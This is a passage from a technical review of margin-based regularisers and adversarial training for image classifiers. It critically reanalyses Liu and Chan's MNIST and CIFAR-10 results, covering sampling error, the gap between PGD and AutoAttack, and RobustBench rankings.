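These results are not comparable with robust accuracy at an L-infinity bound of 8/255. A perturbation within that bound can have an L2 length of about 1.7, which is about 12 times the smallest radius in the table (36/255) and four times the largest (108/255). A certificate at the largest radius covers L-infinity perturbations only up to about 2/255. Robustness to every L-infinity perturbation up to 8/255 guarantees an L2 radius of only 8/255, less than a quarter of the smallest radius in the table.

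Certified accuracy is a lower bound on true robust accuracy, while accuracy under an attack is an upper bound. LipNeXt's 81.7% does not show that it is more robust than an adversarially trained network with a lower score under AutoAttack at 8/255.

*Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (2026) states the certificate for a general $p$-norm, provided that $L$ is measured in the same norm. For L-infinity the radius is $m/(2L)$, but an orthogonal layer with $n$ inputs can stretch the L-infinity norm by a factor of up to $\sqrt n$, so a network with $L=1$ in L2 may have a much larger constant in L-infinity. Tsuzuku and colleagues met the same limit on their small network, where the median L2 radius of 1.02 converts to an L-infinity radius of only 0.036. Kolter and Wong bounded L-infinity perturbations directly and, with the same architecture, certified more than 94% of examples at a radius of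 0.1.

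## Comparison on a multilayer perceptron and a small convolutional network

Most published results for these methods come from different networks, datasets and attacks, so they do not show how the methods rank. Liu and Chan compared weight decay, L-Softmax and EMR on the same two small networks, with and without adversarial training. Both networks use ReLU activations and have no shortcut connections or normalisation layers, so training can enlarge the logits through the weights of any layer.

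| | Multilayer perceptron | Convolutional network |
|---|---|---|
| Dataset | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
| Hidden layers | Four, with 1,024 neurons each | Four convolutional, with 32, 64, 128 and 128 channels |
| Parameters | About 4.0 million | About 276,000 |
| Training | 50 epochs, batches of 100 | 100 epochs, batches of 100 |
| Learning rate | 0.01, divided by 10 at epoch 30 | 0.01, divided by 10 at epochs 75 and 90 |
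| PGD attack | 20 steps of 0.01 | 10 steps of 0.0078 |
| L-infinity bound | 0.1 | 0.031 |
| L-Softmax setting | $m=4$ | $m=1$ |

Adversarial training used the same PGD attack as the test. EMR penalises the input gradients of the logits. The comparison includes its exact form, which uses one gradient per class, and its approximate form, which uses a single gradient.

### Results on the multilayer perceptron

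In the table below, "robust" means accuracy under PGD, and "margin" means the mean effective margin on the test set. Liu and Chan did not report adversarial training with a weight-decay coefficient of 0.1.

| Loss | Weight decay | Standard: clean | Standard: robust | Standard: margin | Adversarial: clean | Adversarial: robust | Adversarial: margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 0.1 | 77.88% | 34.06% | 1.02 | – | – | – |
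| Cross-entropy | 0.01 | 96.54% | 48.41% | 1.31 | 97.66% | 90.11% | 2.27 |
| Cross-entropy | 0.001 | 98.41% | 24.41% | 1.12 | 98.68% | 92.62% | 2.34 |
| Cross-entropy | 0.0001 | 98.33% | 4.69% | 0.79 | 98.98% | 92.24% | 2.13 |
| L-Softmax | 0.1 | 17.83% | 17.27% | 3.21 | – | – | – |
| L-Softmax | 0.01 | 98.00% | 60.59% | 1.91 | 97.57% | 89.88% | 2.28 |
| L-Softmax | 0.001 | 98.63% | 51.07% | 1.81 | 98.72% | 92.60% | 2.35 |
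| L-Softmax | 0.0001 | 98.50% | 28.91% | 1.34 | 99.02% | 92.50% | 2.12 |
| EMR | 0.001 | 97.50% | 87.56% | 2.24 | 98.68% | 92.78% | 2.42 |
| Approximate EMR | 0.001 | 98.44% | 77.09% | 1.73 | 98.75% | 92.76% | 2.35 |

With standard training, raising the weight decay coefficient from 0.0001 to 0.01 increased robust accuracy from 4.69% to 48.41% and lowered clean accuracy by only 1.8 points. At 0.1, both accuracies fell. This fits the earlier result that a strong enough penalty makes the all-zero network the best solution for a deep homogeneous network. The L-Softmax network with the same coefficient of 0.1 came closer to collapsing to zero and classified only 17.83% of the test images correctly.

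Weight decay constrains a deep network's slopes less than a linear classifier's. As Liu, Cui and Chan (2020) showed in *Improve Generalization and Robustness of Neural Networks*, a ReLU network can shift scale from one layer to another without changing its function, and the penalty is smallest when all layers have the same norm. In a network without biases that has $N$ layers of weights, multiplying every layer by $2^{1/N}$ doubles the logits but multiplies the weight-decay penalty by only $4^{1/N}$. This factor is 4 for a linear classifier and 1.32 for a network with five layers of weights, like this perceptron.

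Their alternative penalises the product of the layers' squared norms, which quadruples when the logits double, whatever the depth. The product of the norms also bounds the input gradients of the logits, up to a constant. A second term favours sparse weights within each layer. On MNIST, with a smaller perceptron and a PGD bound of 0.03, the new penalty raised robust accuracy from 87.7% to 90.1% in standard training. The gain is modest, so shifting scale between layers probably explains only a small part of weight decay's weakness.

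L-Softmax raised both clean and robust accuracy at the three smaller weight-decay coefficients. It requires a smaller angle between a feature and its own class's weight vector than ordinary softmax does, so correctly classified images influence training for longer. Its robust accuracy also depended on weight decay, rising from 28.91% to 60.59% as the coefficient increased from 0.0001 to 0.01. L-Softmax does not limit how much the earlier layers amplify a perturbation, but weight decay partly does.

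EMR had by far the largest effect. Adding EMR to cross-entropy with a weight-decay coefficient of 0.001 raised robust accuracy from 24.41% to 87.56%, doubled the mean effective margin and lowered clean accuracy by 0.9 points. Liu and Chan call the result comparable to adversarial training, but the network misclassified 12.4% of the attacked images, compared with 7.4% for the best network trained adversarially with cross-entropy.

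Approximate EMR reached 77.09% with no loss of clean accuracy. It needs one extra input gradient per batch, whereas the attack in adversarial training needs twenty. On this task, the approximate form may therefore offer much of the robustness of adversarial training for much less computation, although EMR also has to differentiate its gradient a second time, and Liu and Chan did not time the small networks.

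### Results on the convolutional network

CIFAR-10 is a harder test, and none of the regularisers came close to adversarial training on it:

| Loss | Weight decay | Standard: clean | Standard: robust | Standard: margin | Adversarial: clean | Adversarial: robust | Adversarial: margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 0.01 | 55.77% | 4.19% | 0.41 | 34.73% | 22.98% | 1.22 |
| Cross-entropy | 0.001 | 82.10% | 0.68% | 0.30 | 60.27% | 32.47% | 1.09 |
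| Cross-entropy | 0.0001 | 83.00% | 0.50% | 0.23 | 63.59% | 32.58% | 1.03 |
| L-Softmax, $m=1$ | 0.01 | 55.06% | 4.90% | 0.43 | 34.62% | 22.87% | 1.21 |
| L-Softmax, $m=1$ | 0.001 | 82.39% | 0.81% | 0.28 | 60.47% | 32.29% | 1.08 |
| L-Softmax, $m=1$ | 0.0001 | 82.73% | 0.29% | 0.23 | 63.09% | 32.96% | 1.03 |
| EMR | 0.0005 | 69.78% | 16.37% | 0.70 | 62.79% | 33.41% | 1.08 |
| Approximate EMR | 0.0005 | 71.09% | 15.05% | 0.68 | 63.15% | 33.63% | 1.07 |

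With standard training, increasing the weight-decay coefficient from 0.0001 to 0.01 lowered clean accuracy by 27 points and raised robust accuracy by less than four. EMR had a much better trade-off, but adversarial training had a better one still. Relative to cross-entropy with a coefficient of 0.0001, EMR gained 15.9 points of robust accuracy and lost 13.2 points of clean accuracy. Adversarial training with the same coefficient gained 32.1 points and lost 19.4, so it gained more robust accuracy for each point of clean accuracy lost.

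Exact EMR probably saves no computation here either. It needs ten input gradients per batch, as many as ten-step PGD, and then has to differentiate through all of them. The approximate form avoids most of this work and had almost the same accuracy.

### Why the methods converge under adversarial training

Under adversarial training, every loss gave nearly the same result if weight decay was not too strong. On the perceptron, the highest robust accuracies for cross-entropy, L-Softmax and EMR were 92.62%, 92.60% and 92.78%. The weight-decay coefficient mattered more than the loss. On the convolutional network, a coefficient of 0.01 lowered robust accuracy by almost ten points compared with 0.0001.

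This is partly because Liu and Chan used a much weaker EMR penalty with adversarial training. They lowered its coefficient from 0.1 to 0.0003 on the perceptron and from 0.01 to 0.001 on the convolutional network. The perceptron also had little room to improve, because its robust accuracy was only six points below its clean accuracy.

The convolutional network had a gap of 31 points, so lack of room for improvement cannot be the reason there. More likely, the network was too small to fit the perturbed images. Adversarial training lowered its clean accuracy from 83.00% to 63.59%, and it misclassified about two thirds of the test images under attack. When the attack can still make the network misclassify a training image, enlarging the logits does not lower the adversarial loss, so the scale problem that EMR was designed to correct does not arise.

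### Which images enter the mean margin

The L-Softmax perceptron with a weight-decay coefficient of 0.1 had the largest mean effective margin in the experiment, 3.21, although it misclassified 82% of the test images. Misclassified images have negative effective margins by definition, so the mean almost certainly excludes them.

The reported standard deviation confirms this. If a share $q$ of the images have margins of zero or less and the mean over all images is a positive number $\mu$, the standard deviation must be at least

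$$\mu\sqrt{\frac{q}{1-q}}$$

With $\mu=3.21$ and $q=0.8217$, this is 6.9. Liu and Chan report 1.16, so their average must cover only the correctly classified images. They say they used only these images for their margin plots, because an attacker would target these, but they do not repeat this statement for the tables.

A network can therefore raise its mean margin by misclassifying images close to the boundary. If misclassified images counted as zero, the collapsed L-Softmax network's mean would be 0.57, compared with 1.26 for cross-entropy with a coefficient of 0.01 and 2.18 for EMR. On CIFAR-10, adversarial training with a coefficient of 0.01 has the highest mean in the table, 1.22. Counting misclassified images as zero would lower it to 0.42, below the 0.65 that the run with a coefficient of 0.0001 would have.

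The mean effective margin does not always predict robust accuracy, even between networks with similar clean accuracy. On the perceptron with standard training, the best L-Softmax network had a mean effective margin of 1.91 and a robust accuracy of 60.59%. Approximate EMR had a smaller mean margin, 1.73, but a higher robust accuracy, 77.09%.

One possible reason is that the effective margin estimates an L2 distance, while the attack has an L-infinity bound. For a locally linear network on MNIST's 784 pixels, an L2 margin of 2.24 can correspond to an L-infinity margin anywhere between 0.08 and 2.24, depending on how evenly the gradient is spread over the pixels. The variation in margin between images also matters, because robust accuracy is the share of images whose margin exceeds a fixed bound. The linear estimate may also be wrong at the distances the attack covers.

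The margins on the training set are harder to interpret. For cross-entropy and L-Softmax with standard training, they were within 0.1 of the test margins on both networks, but the perceptron with EMR had a mean margin of 4.41 on training images and 2.24 on test images. EMR penalises the gradients at the training images, so it may have flattened the network there more than elsewhere. If so, this result shows the same weakness of measuring slopes at single points as the two ReLU networks of Vardi and colleagues.

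Adversarial training without EMR shows the opposite pattern, with a mean margin of about 1.2 on the perceptron's training images and 2.1 to 2.3 on its test images. Liu and Chan may have measured the training margins on perturbed images, which lie closer to the boundary. But adversarial training with EMR had mean margins of 3.83 on training images and 2.42 on test images, and approximate EMR with standard training had 0.85 and 1.73. Neither explanation accounts for all of these figures, so the test margins are safer to compare.

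### The L-Softmax runs with m = 1

Liu and Chan conclude that L-Softmax increases the effective margin of the perceptron but not of the convolutional network. Their convolutional runs cannot support the claim about that network, because the runs used $m=1$, which makes L-Softmax identical to ordinary softmax. Liu and Chan chose this value because training did not converge with a larger one.

L-Softmax does not require this choice on CIFAR-10. Liu and colleagues, who proposed the loss, trained a deeper convolutional network on the same dataset with $m=2$, 3 and 4. Their network used batch normalisation, which may have made training easier, and they blended in the ordinary logit when training did not converge. Liu and Chan do not mention trying either remedy. It is still unclear whether a real angular margin would make the small convolutional network more robust.

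The runs are still useful as accidental repeats of the cross-entropy experiment. Under adversarial training, the robust accuracies in the three pairs differ by 0.11, 0.18 and 0.38 points. If the runs in each pair differ only by random variation, these gaps imply a standard deviation of about 0.18 points for a single run. This estimate uses only three pairs, and the two implementations may have differed in some detail, such as the last layer's bias.

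The perceptron's L-Softmax results under adversarial training look surprisingly similar to these repetitions. Their robust accuracies differ from those of cross-entropy by 0.02 to 0.26 points, and their mean test margins by 0.01. With standard training and a coefficient of 0.001, the same loss had raised the mean margin from 1.12 to 1.81. Adversarial training may remove the whole effect of L-Softmax, but the figures would also look like this if these runs had used $m=1$ by mistake. Liu and Chan give $m=4$ for the perceptron, and confirming this would require checking the training code.

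### Sampling error and repeated runs

The gains from EMR under adversarial training are small enough to require a comparison with chance. Both test sets contain 10,000 images. If a network's true robust accuracy is $p$, the standard error of its measured accuracy on $n$ images is

$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

This gives 0.26 points for the perceptron and 0.47 for the convolutional network. If two networks were tested on separate sets of images, the standard error of their difference would be about 1.4 times as large:

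| | Perceptron | Convolutional network |
|---|---|---|
| Best cross-entropy run | 92.62% | 32.58% |
| Exact EMR | 92.78% | 33.41% |
| Gain | 0.16 points | 0.83 points |
| Standard error of the difference | 0.37 points | 0.67 points |

By this measure, neither gain is distinguishable from sampling error. However, the measure is too strict because Liu and Chan tested all the networks on the same images. The comparison should therefore depend on how many images one network gets right under attack and the other gets wrong.

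The perceptron's gain is 16 images, which would exceed two standard errors only if the two networks disagreed on at most 64 images. Each network fails on more than 700 images, so they may well disagree on more than 64. The convolutional network's gain is 83 images, which would exceed two standard errors even if the networks disagreed on about 1,700. Sampling error alone is therefore a weaker objection to the CIFAR-10 result than it appears from the table.

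Training again from different random weights would also change the results. Liu and Chan report no repeated runs for these accuracies. The plus-or-minus figures in their tables describe how the margins vary between images, not between trained networks. Other papers give some idea of the variation to expect:

- *Annealing Self-Distillation Rectification Improves Adversarial Training* (2023) reports a standard deviation of 0.18 points over five runs of adversarial training, for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 under 100-step PGD.
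- *Robustifying $\ell_\infty$ Adversarial Training to the Union of Perturbation Models* (2021) reports 0.61 and 0.74 points for two variants of adversarial training, over four runs each, at an L-infinity bound of 0.03.
- Liu, Cui and Chan report 0.33 points for an adversarially trained perceptron on MNIST and 0.09 for a convolutional network.

Certified robustness can vary far more. *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds* (2026) found a standard deviation of 28.8% over only ten random seeds. This is weak evidence about accuracy under PGD, but it is a reason not to assume that any measure of robustness is stable across seeds.

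The 0.16-point gain on the perceptron is no larger than ordinary variation between runs. The convolutional result is more credible. If the $m=1$ runs count as cross-entropy, four adversarially trained networks without EMR and with a coefficient of 0.001 or 0.0001 reached between 32.29% and 32.96%. Both networks with EMR did better, at 33.41% and 33.63%, and their average was just under one point higher.

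That difference may still not come from EMR. The EMR runs used a weight-decay coefficient of 0.0005, and Liu and Chan do not report cross-entropy results at this value. They also do not explain how they chose the EMR coefficient for the small networks, and they describe a separate validation set only for their larger networks. If they chose the coefficient by test accuracy, the reported gain is somewhat too high.

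Under standard training, EMR beats the best cross-entropy network by 39 points on the perceptron and 12 on the convolutional network. Both gaps are many times the size of any of these estimates of variation, so chance cannot explain them.

### Only one attack

The remaining doubt about those large gains is whether PGD missed adversarial examples. Liu and Chan tested the small networks only with PGD on cross-entropy and used AutoAttack for their larger ones. The robust accuracies in both tables are therefore upper bounds, and some may be much looser than others.

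Gradient masking by large logits is unlikely to explain EMR's advantage. EMR penalises steep logits, which tends to keep them small, whereas logits can grow larger in a cross-entropy network with weak weight decay. Any such masking would therefore probably make the baseline look more robust than it is and understate EMR's advantage.

L-Softmax is more prone to the problem. For example, two weight vectors might have equal length and be 90° apart, with a feature between them, 18° from its own class's vector. In training with $m=4$, the true class's logit is proportional to $\cos 72°\approx0.31$, the same as the other class's logit. At test time, it is proportional to $\cos 18°\approx0.95$. The example therefore has a clear logit margin at test time even though it has none in the training loss, and further training increases the test-time margin. Part of the 60.59% could therefore come from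 weaker attack gradients, although the rise in the effective margin, which does not depend on the scale of the logits, suggests that the boundary moved too.

Small logits do not rule out other kinds of masking. Like EMR, the linearised loss that Brooks, Davel and Mouton tested uses the input gradients of the logits, and its apparent robustness vanished under AutoAttack. EMR might not fail in the same way, because it differentiates these gradients fully, while that loss held them constant in backpropagation. But PGD can still miss a nearby decision boundary, and this is worth checking because the perceptron's effective margin is much larger on training images than on test images.

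Running AutoAttack on the standard-training networks would be quick if the weights still exist, because it needs no new training. The gradient-free Square Attack would be especially informative for the perceptron with EMR. If its 87.56% fell only slightly, the gain would be good evidence that a gradient penalty can move the boundary on MNIST without adversarial examples. Under adversarial training, even a small difference in the attack's effectiveness could matter. Croce and Hein changed only PGD's loss and measured an average drop several times larger than EMR's gain on the convolutional network.

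## Comparison on wide residual networks under stronger attacks

Liu and Chan ran their main comparison on two larger networks, a ResNet-18 and a WRN-34-10. The WRN-34-10 has layers ten times as wide as those of an ordinary residual network. They used some form of adversarial training in every run, so the results show what a regulariser adds to it. They tested both networks with AutoAttack as well as PGD, and the methods rank differently under the two attacks.

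### Training and tuning

Liu and Chan ran adversarial training for 100 epochs and TRADES for 130. To limit robust overfitting, they held back 2,000 of the 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images and kept the checkpoint with the highest robust accuracy on them. The L-infinity bound was 0.031, slightly below 8/255, in both training and testing. For testing, they started PGD from the unmodified image because random starts made the attack weaker.

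Besides the methods described above, they included MART (misclassification-aware adversarial training), which treats an image differently depending on whether the network classifies it correctly. They did not tune all the methods equally:

| Method | Settings | Checkpoint |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training, TRADES | Searched weight decay from 0.0002 to 0.001 | Best on validation images |
| Loss-gradient penalty | Defaults | Best on validation images |
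| Hypersphere embedding | Defaults of the official code | Best on validation images |
| EMR with either of the first two | Grid search over strength and temperature | Best on validation images |
| MAIL, with and without EMR | Defaults for MAIL | Final epoch, trained on all 50,000 images |
| MART | Network released by its developers | As released |
| MART with EMR | Defaults for MART, newly trained | Best on validation images |

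The search over weight decay makes the two main baselines stronger than in many comparisons. However, Liu and Chan's plot of the EMR search shows accuracy on test images under ten-step PGD. If they chose the settings by that measure, the reported EMR results are slightly too high.

### Results

The last column is the difference between accuracy under 100-step PGD and under AutoAttack. All networks in this table are WRN-34-10s.

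| Training | Clean | PGD, 100 steps | AutoAttack | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training (AT) | 87.35% | 52.30% | 50.31% | 1.99 |
| AT, loss-gradient penalty | 87.49% | 52.42% | 50.42% | 2.00 |
| AT, hypersphere embedding | 84.53% | 59.80% | 51.88% | 7.92 |
| AT, EMR | 85.74% | 54.62% | 52.20% | 2.42 |
| TRADES | 82.95% | 56.17% | 52.19% | 3.98 |
| TRADES, loss-gradient penalty | 84.18% | 55.90% | 52.41% | 3.49 |
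| TRADES, hypersphere embedding | 79.61% | 57.99% | 51.49% | 6.50 |
| TRADES, EMR | 83.03% | 56.89% | 52.73% | 4.16 |
| AT, MAIL | 86.96% | 54.53% | 45.07% | 9.46 |
| AT, MAIL, EMR | 87.33% | 56.00% | 46.25% | 9.75 |
| TRADES, MAIL | 84.82% | 54.69% | 51.97% | 2.72 |
| TRADES, MAIL, EMR | 85.37% | 56.21% | 53.29% | 2.92 |
| MART | 83.62% | 56.43% | 51.40% | 5.03 |
| MART, EMR | 83.55% | 57.43% | 52.16% | 5.27 |

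On the ResNet-18, Liu and Chan tested fewer combinations:

| Training | Clean | PGD, 100 steps | AutoAttack | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AT | 83.39% | 50.07% | 46.90% | 3.17 |
| AT, loss-gradient penalty | 84.01% | 49.66% | 46.52% | 3.14 |
| AT, EMR | 81.71% | 51.18% | 47.94% | 3.24 |
| TRADES | 79.68% | 53.00% | 48.56% | 4.44 |
| TRADES, loss-gradient penalty | 78.61% | 53.08% | 48.48% | 4.60 |
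| TRADES, EMR | 79.59% | 53.01% | 48.86% | 4.15 |

### How the ranking changes under AutoAttack

Adversarial training with hypersphere embedding ranks first of the 14 wide networks under PGD but eighth under AutoAttack. EMR with adversarial training rises from eleventh under PGD to fourth under AutoAttack, and the combination of TRADES, MAIL and EMR rises from sixth to first. Excluding the two networks that combine MAIL with plain adversarial training, robust accuracy varies by 7.5 points under PGD but by only 3.0 under AutoAttack.

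For hypersphere embedding, raising the number of PGD steps from 10 to 100 lowered accuracy by only 0.6 points, less than for plain adversarial training, but AutoAttack lowered it by a further 7.9 points. Running PGD for longer would therefore not have exposed the problem, since a stable result under more steps shows only that this version of PGD has converged. The missing scale in the method's attack loss probably explains most of the gap between PGD and AutoAttack.

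The gap is even larger for MAIL with plain adversarial training, possibly because of how MAIL weights images. It multiplies the loss on each image by a logistic function of the probability margin. With plain adversarial training, Liu and Chan used a slope of 30, so the weight falls from 0.89 at a margin of zero to 0.001 at a margin of 0.3. An image with a margin of 0.3 or more under the training attack therefore has almost no effect on training, even if a better attack would still change its prediction. With TRADES, the slope was only 5, the weights at the same two margins were 0.56 and 0.22, and the gap was 2.7 points.

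Liu and Chan expected EMR to help MAIL by making its weights reflect the effective margin rather than the scale of the logits. EMR raised MAIL's accuracy under AutoAttack by 1.2 points, but the gap between accuracy under PGD and under AutoAttack did not shrink. This suggests that the scale of the logits is not the main reason PGD overestimates MAIL's robustness.

Using the final epoch also puts MAIL at a disadvantage. In *Parameter Interpolation Adversarial Training for Robust Image Classification*, Liu, Yang and colleagues (2025) found that the accuracy of a ResNet-18 trained with MAIL fell under AutoAttack from 45.2% at the best checkpoint to 43.0% at the last. A drop of this size would account for less than half of the 5.2 points by which MAIL trails plain adversarial training in Liu and Chan's table. It would not explain the gap between the attacks, because accuracy under PGD fell even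 more, from 51.2% to 47.1%.

The same experiments on a WRN-32-10 confirm two of the changes in rank. MAIL was 3.8 points ahead of adversarial training under 20-step PGD and 0.5 points behind it under AutoAttack. MART was 1.3 points ahead of TRADES under PGD and 0.8 points behind it under AutoAttack.

EMR keeps much more of its gain under AutoAttack than hypersphere embedding does. Across the five pairs of wide networks with and without EMR, the average gain was 1.4 points under PGD and 1.1 under AutoAttack, so about four fifths of it remained. When Liu and Chan added hypersphere embedding to adversarial training, the gain fell from 7.5 points under PGD to 1.6 under AutoAttack. With TRADES, a gain of 1.8 points became a loss of 0.7.

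### Which gains exceed chance

As with the small networks, whether a gain exceeds sampling error depends on how many images exactly one of the two networks classifies correctly under attack. The last column below gives the largest number of such images for which the gain still exceeds two standard errors.

| Addition | Gain under AutoAttack | Largest number of disagreements |
|---|---|---|
| EMR to AT | 1.89 points | 8,930 |
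| Hypersphere embedding to AT | 1.57 | 6,162 |
| EMR to TRADES with MAIL | 1.32 | 4,356 |
| EMR to AT with MAIL | 1.18 | 3,481 |
| EMR to AT, ResNet-18 | 1.04 | 2,704 |
| EMR to MART | 0.76 | 1,444 |
| EMR to TRADES | 0.54 | 729 |
| EMR to TRADES, ResNet-18 | 0.30 | 225 |

If two networks were each right on a random half of the images, they would disagree on about 5,000, and networks trained on the same data should disagree on fewer. The gains from adding EMR or hypersphere embedding to plain adversarial training therefore clearly exceed sampling error. The gain from adding EMR to TRADES would exceed it only if the two networks agreed on almost 93% of the images, which is doubtful.

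Variation between training runs adds to this uncertainty, and Liu and Chan report only one accuracy for each method. *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) reports an accuracy of 46.95 ± 0.54% under AutoAttack for adversarial training of a similar ResNet-18. If 0.54 points is the standard deviation between runs, the difference between two single runs has a standard deviation of 0.76 points. EMR's gain on adversarial training is 2.5 times this figure, but its gain on TRADES is below it.

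EMR raised accuracy under AutoAttack in all seven pairs, by one point on average. This consistency is better evidence than any single small gain. If EMR had no effect, the probability of seven gains out of seven would be 1 in 128. This calculation somewhat overstates the evidence for EMR, because Liu and Chan searched for its settings. Their appendix also gives settings for EMR with LBGAT, another form of adversarial training, but their tables contain no result for it.

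A consistent gain could also have causes other than the penalty. The MART network without EMR came from MART's developers, while Liu and Chan trained the one with EMR. With plain adversarial training, the two runs differed in weight decay as well as EMR.

### Differences between training recipes

When Liu and Chan added each method to plain adversarial training, EMR beat hypersphere embedding by only 0.32 points, and they had tuned only EMR. Pang and colleagues had reached 53.2% under AutoAttack with hypersphere embedding on the same architecture, which is higher than both of those results. Liu and Chan's comparison therefore does not show that EMR is better.

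Published results for the baselines vary even more. The table gives accuracy under AutoAttack, at a bound of 8/255 or 0.031, for wide networks trained without extra images. The first row gives results from the RobustBench leaderboard for networks from the developers of the two methods.

| Results from | Network | AT | TRADES |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original developers | WRN-34-10 | 44.0% | 53.1% |
| Jin and colleagues | WRN-34-10 | 46.3% | 52.7% |
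| Liu, Yang and colleagues | WRN-32-10 | 47.8% | 50.4% |
| Liu and Chan | WRN-34-10 | 50.3% | 52.2% |
| Xu and colleagues | WRN-28-10 | 53.2% | 54.3% |

The results for adversarial training span nine points, although the method is nominally the same. The networks differ slightly in depth, but weight decay and the choice of checkpoint can each account for several points. Pang and colleagues found that weight decay could change robust accuracy by more than seven points. Liu, Yang and colleagues lost five points on a ResNet-18 by using the last checkpoint instead of the best one.

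EMR improved the balance between clean and robust accuracy in Liu and Chan's own experiments. Combined with adversarial training, it matched the robust accuracy of TRADES and had 2.8 points more clean accuracy. But Xu and colleagues' adversarially trained network, which did not use EMR, had the same clean accuracy as the EMR network (85.7%) and one point higher robust accuracy. A developer might gain as much by improving the rest of the training procedure as by adding EMR.

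### The current standing on RobustBench

Liu and Chan's results date from 2022, and the best networks are now far more robust. In April 2026, RobustBench ranked a WRN-94-16 by Bartoldson and colleagues first for CIFAR-10 at a bound of 8/255, with 73.7% robust and 93.7% clean accuracy. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword*, published in June 2026, still ranks it first. Liu and Chan's best network, with 53.3% robust accuracy, would rank 67th of 100. Even in 2022, it was well below the best result, since the leaderboard includes a network from March 2021 with 66.6%, though that network was trained on additional images.

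RobustBench ranks networks by their lowest robust accuracy under any accepted attack. Its founding paper, *RobustBench*, invites researchers to submit adaptive attacks because AutoAttack can overestimate robustness. For example, the second network on the list had 75.3% robust accuracy under AutoAttack, but an attack adapted to its unusual activation functions reduced this to 73.1%. A network built around a differential equation fell from 71.3% to 64.2%.

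### Additional data, model size and training length

The leading network's training data included 300 million synthetic images as well as CIFAR-10. The best listed network trained without additional or synthetic images is a WRN-34-20, with 58.1%. A WRN-34-10, the architecture that Liu and Chan used, reached 58.0% under the same restriction, almost five points more than their best result.

Some projects entered several networks that differ mainly in data or size, which gives a rough idea of what each contributes:

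| Change | Before | After | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Additional images, WRN-70-16 | 57.1% | 65.9% | 8.7 points |
| ResNet-18 to WRN-28-10, 100 million synthetic images | 58.5% | 63.4% | 4.9 |
| WRN-28-10 to WRN-70-16, 100 million synthetic images | 63.4% | 66.1% | 2.7 |
| WRN-82-8 to WRN-94-16, 300 million synthetic images | 71.6% | 73.7% | 2.1 |

The quality of synthetic images seems to matter as well as their number. A WRN-28-10 from 2021 reached 63.4% with 100 million synthetic images, while the same architecture reached 67.3% in 2023 with 20 million images from better diffusion models. The training procedures may also have differed.

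The effect of training length is harder to separate because the leaderboard does not list it. Longer training can reduce robust accuracy through robust overfitting when no new images are added, but using hundreds of millions of images even once requires a long run. Liu and Chan trained for 100 epochs on 48,000 images, or 4.8 million images counting repeats. A single pass over 300 million images would process more than 60 times as many.

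Recent work without such large datasets reports much lower figures. The method of Liu, Yang and colleagues averages the network's parameters between epochs and penalises differences in direction between the clean and adversarial logit vectors. It reached 53.8% robust accuracy on a WRN-32-10. Jin and colleagues fine-tuned an existing WRN-28-10 with their S2O penalty and one million synthetic images, which raised robust accuracy from 61.0% to 61.4%. The starting network had already been trained with synthetic images, so the 0.4-point gain comes from fine-tuning with S2O.

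Robust networks still have lower clean accuracy than comparable networks with standard training. *VanillaBench* (2026) compared robust CIFAR-10 networks with standard networks of the same architecture and found differences of 4.8 to 7.8 points.

### Explicit margin terms on the leaderboard

Judging by their titles and RobustBench's notes, none of the ten highest entries adds an explicit margin term to the training loss. They rely on synthetic images, larger or redesigned networks, mixtures of two networks, changes to the activations after training, and a modified Kullback–Leibler loss. The methods described in earlier sections that do have such a term or a related constraint on the features stand lower:

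| Rank | Method | Network | Synthetic images | Clean | Robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18 | DyART | WRN-28-10 | 10 million | 93.7% | 63.9% |
| 62 | Hypersphere embedding | WRN-34-20 | None | 85.1% | 53.7% |
| 81 | Fixed class centres | ResNet-32 | None | 80.9% | 43.5% |
| 84 | MMA | WRN-28-4 | None | 84.4% | 41.4% |

These ranks partly reflect the age of the methods and the size of their networks, so it is fairer to compare DyART with other WRN-28-10s. It did slightly better than the 2021 network, which used ten times as many synthetic images as DyART, but 3.4 points worse than the 2023 network, which used twice as many as DyART. Because the images came from different generators, neither comparison isolates the effect of DyART's margin term.

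RobustBench's figure for MMA is almost six points lower than the one Ding and colleagues reported under PGD. Liu and Chan left MMA out of their comparison because it performed poorly under AutoAttack.

Helper-based adversarial training, which ranks second on the list after DyART, tries to reduce the margin because an excessive margin lowers clean accuracy. It uses the outputs of a network with standard training to guide the robust network. With additional training images, a WRN-34-10 trained this way reached 91.5% clean and 62.8% robust accuracy.
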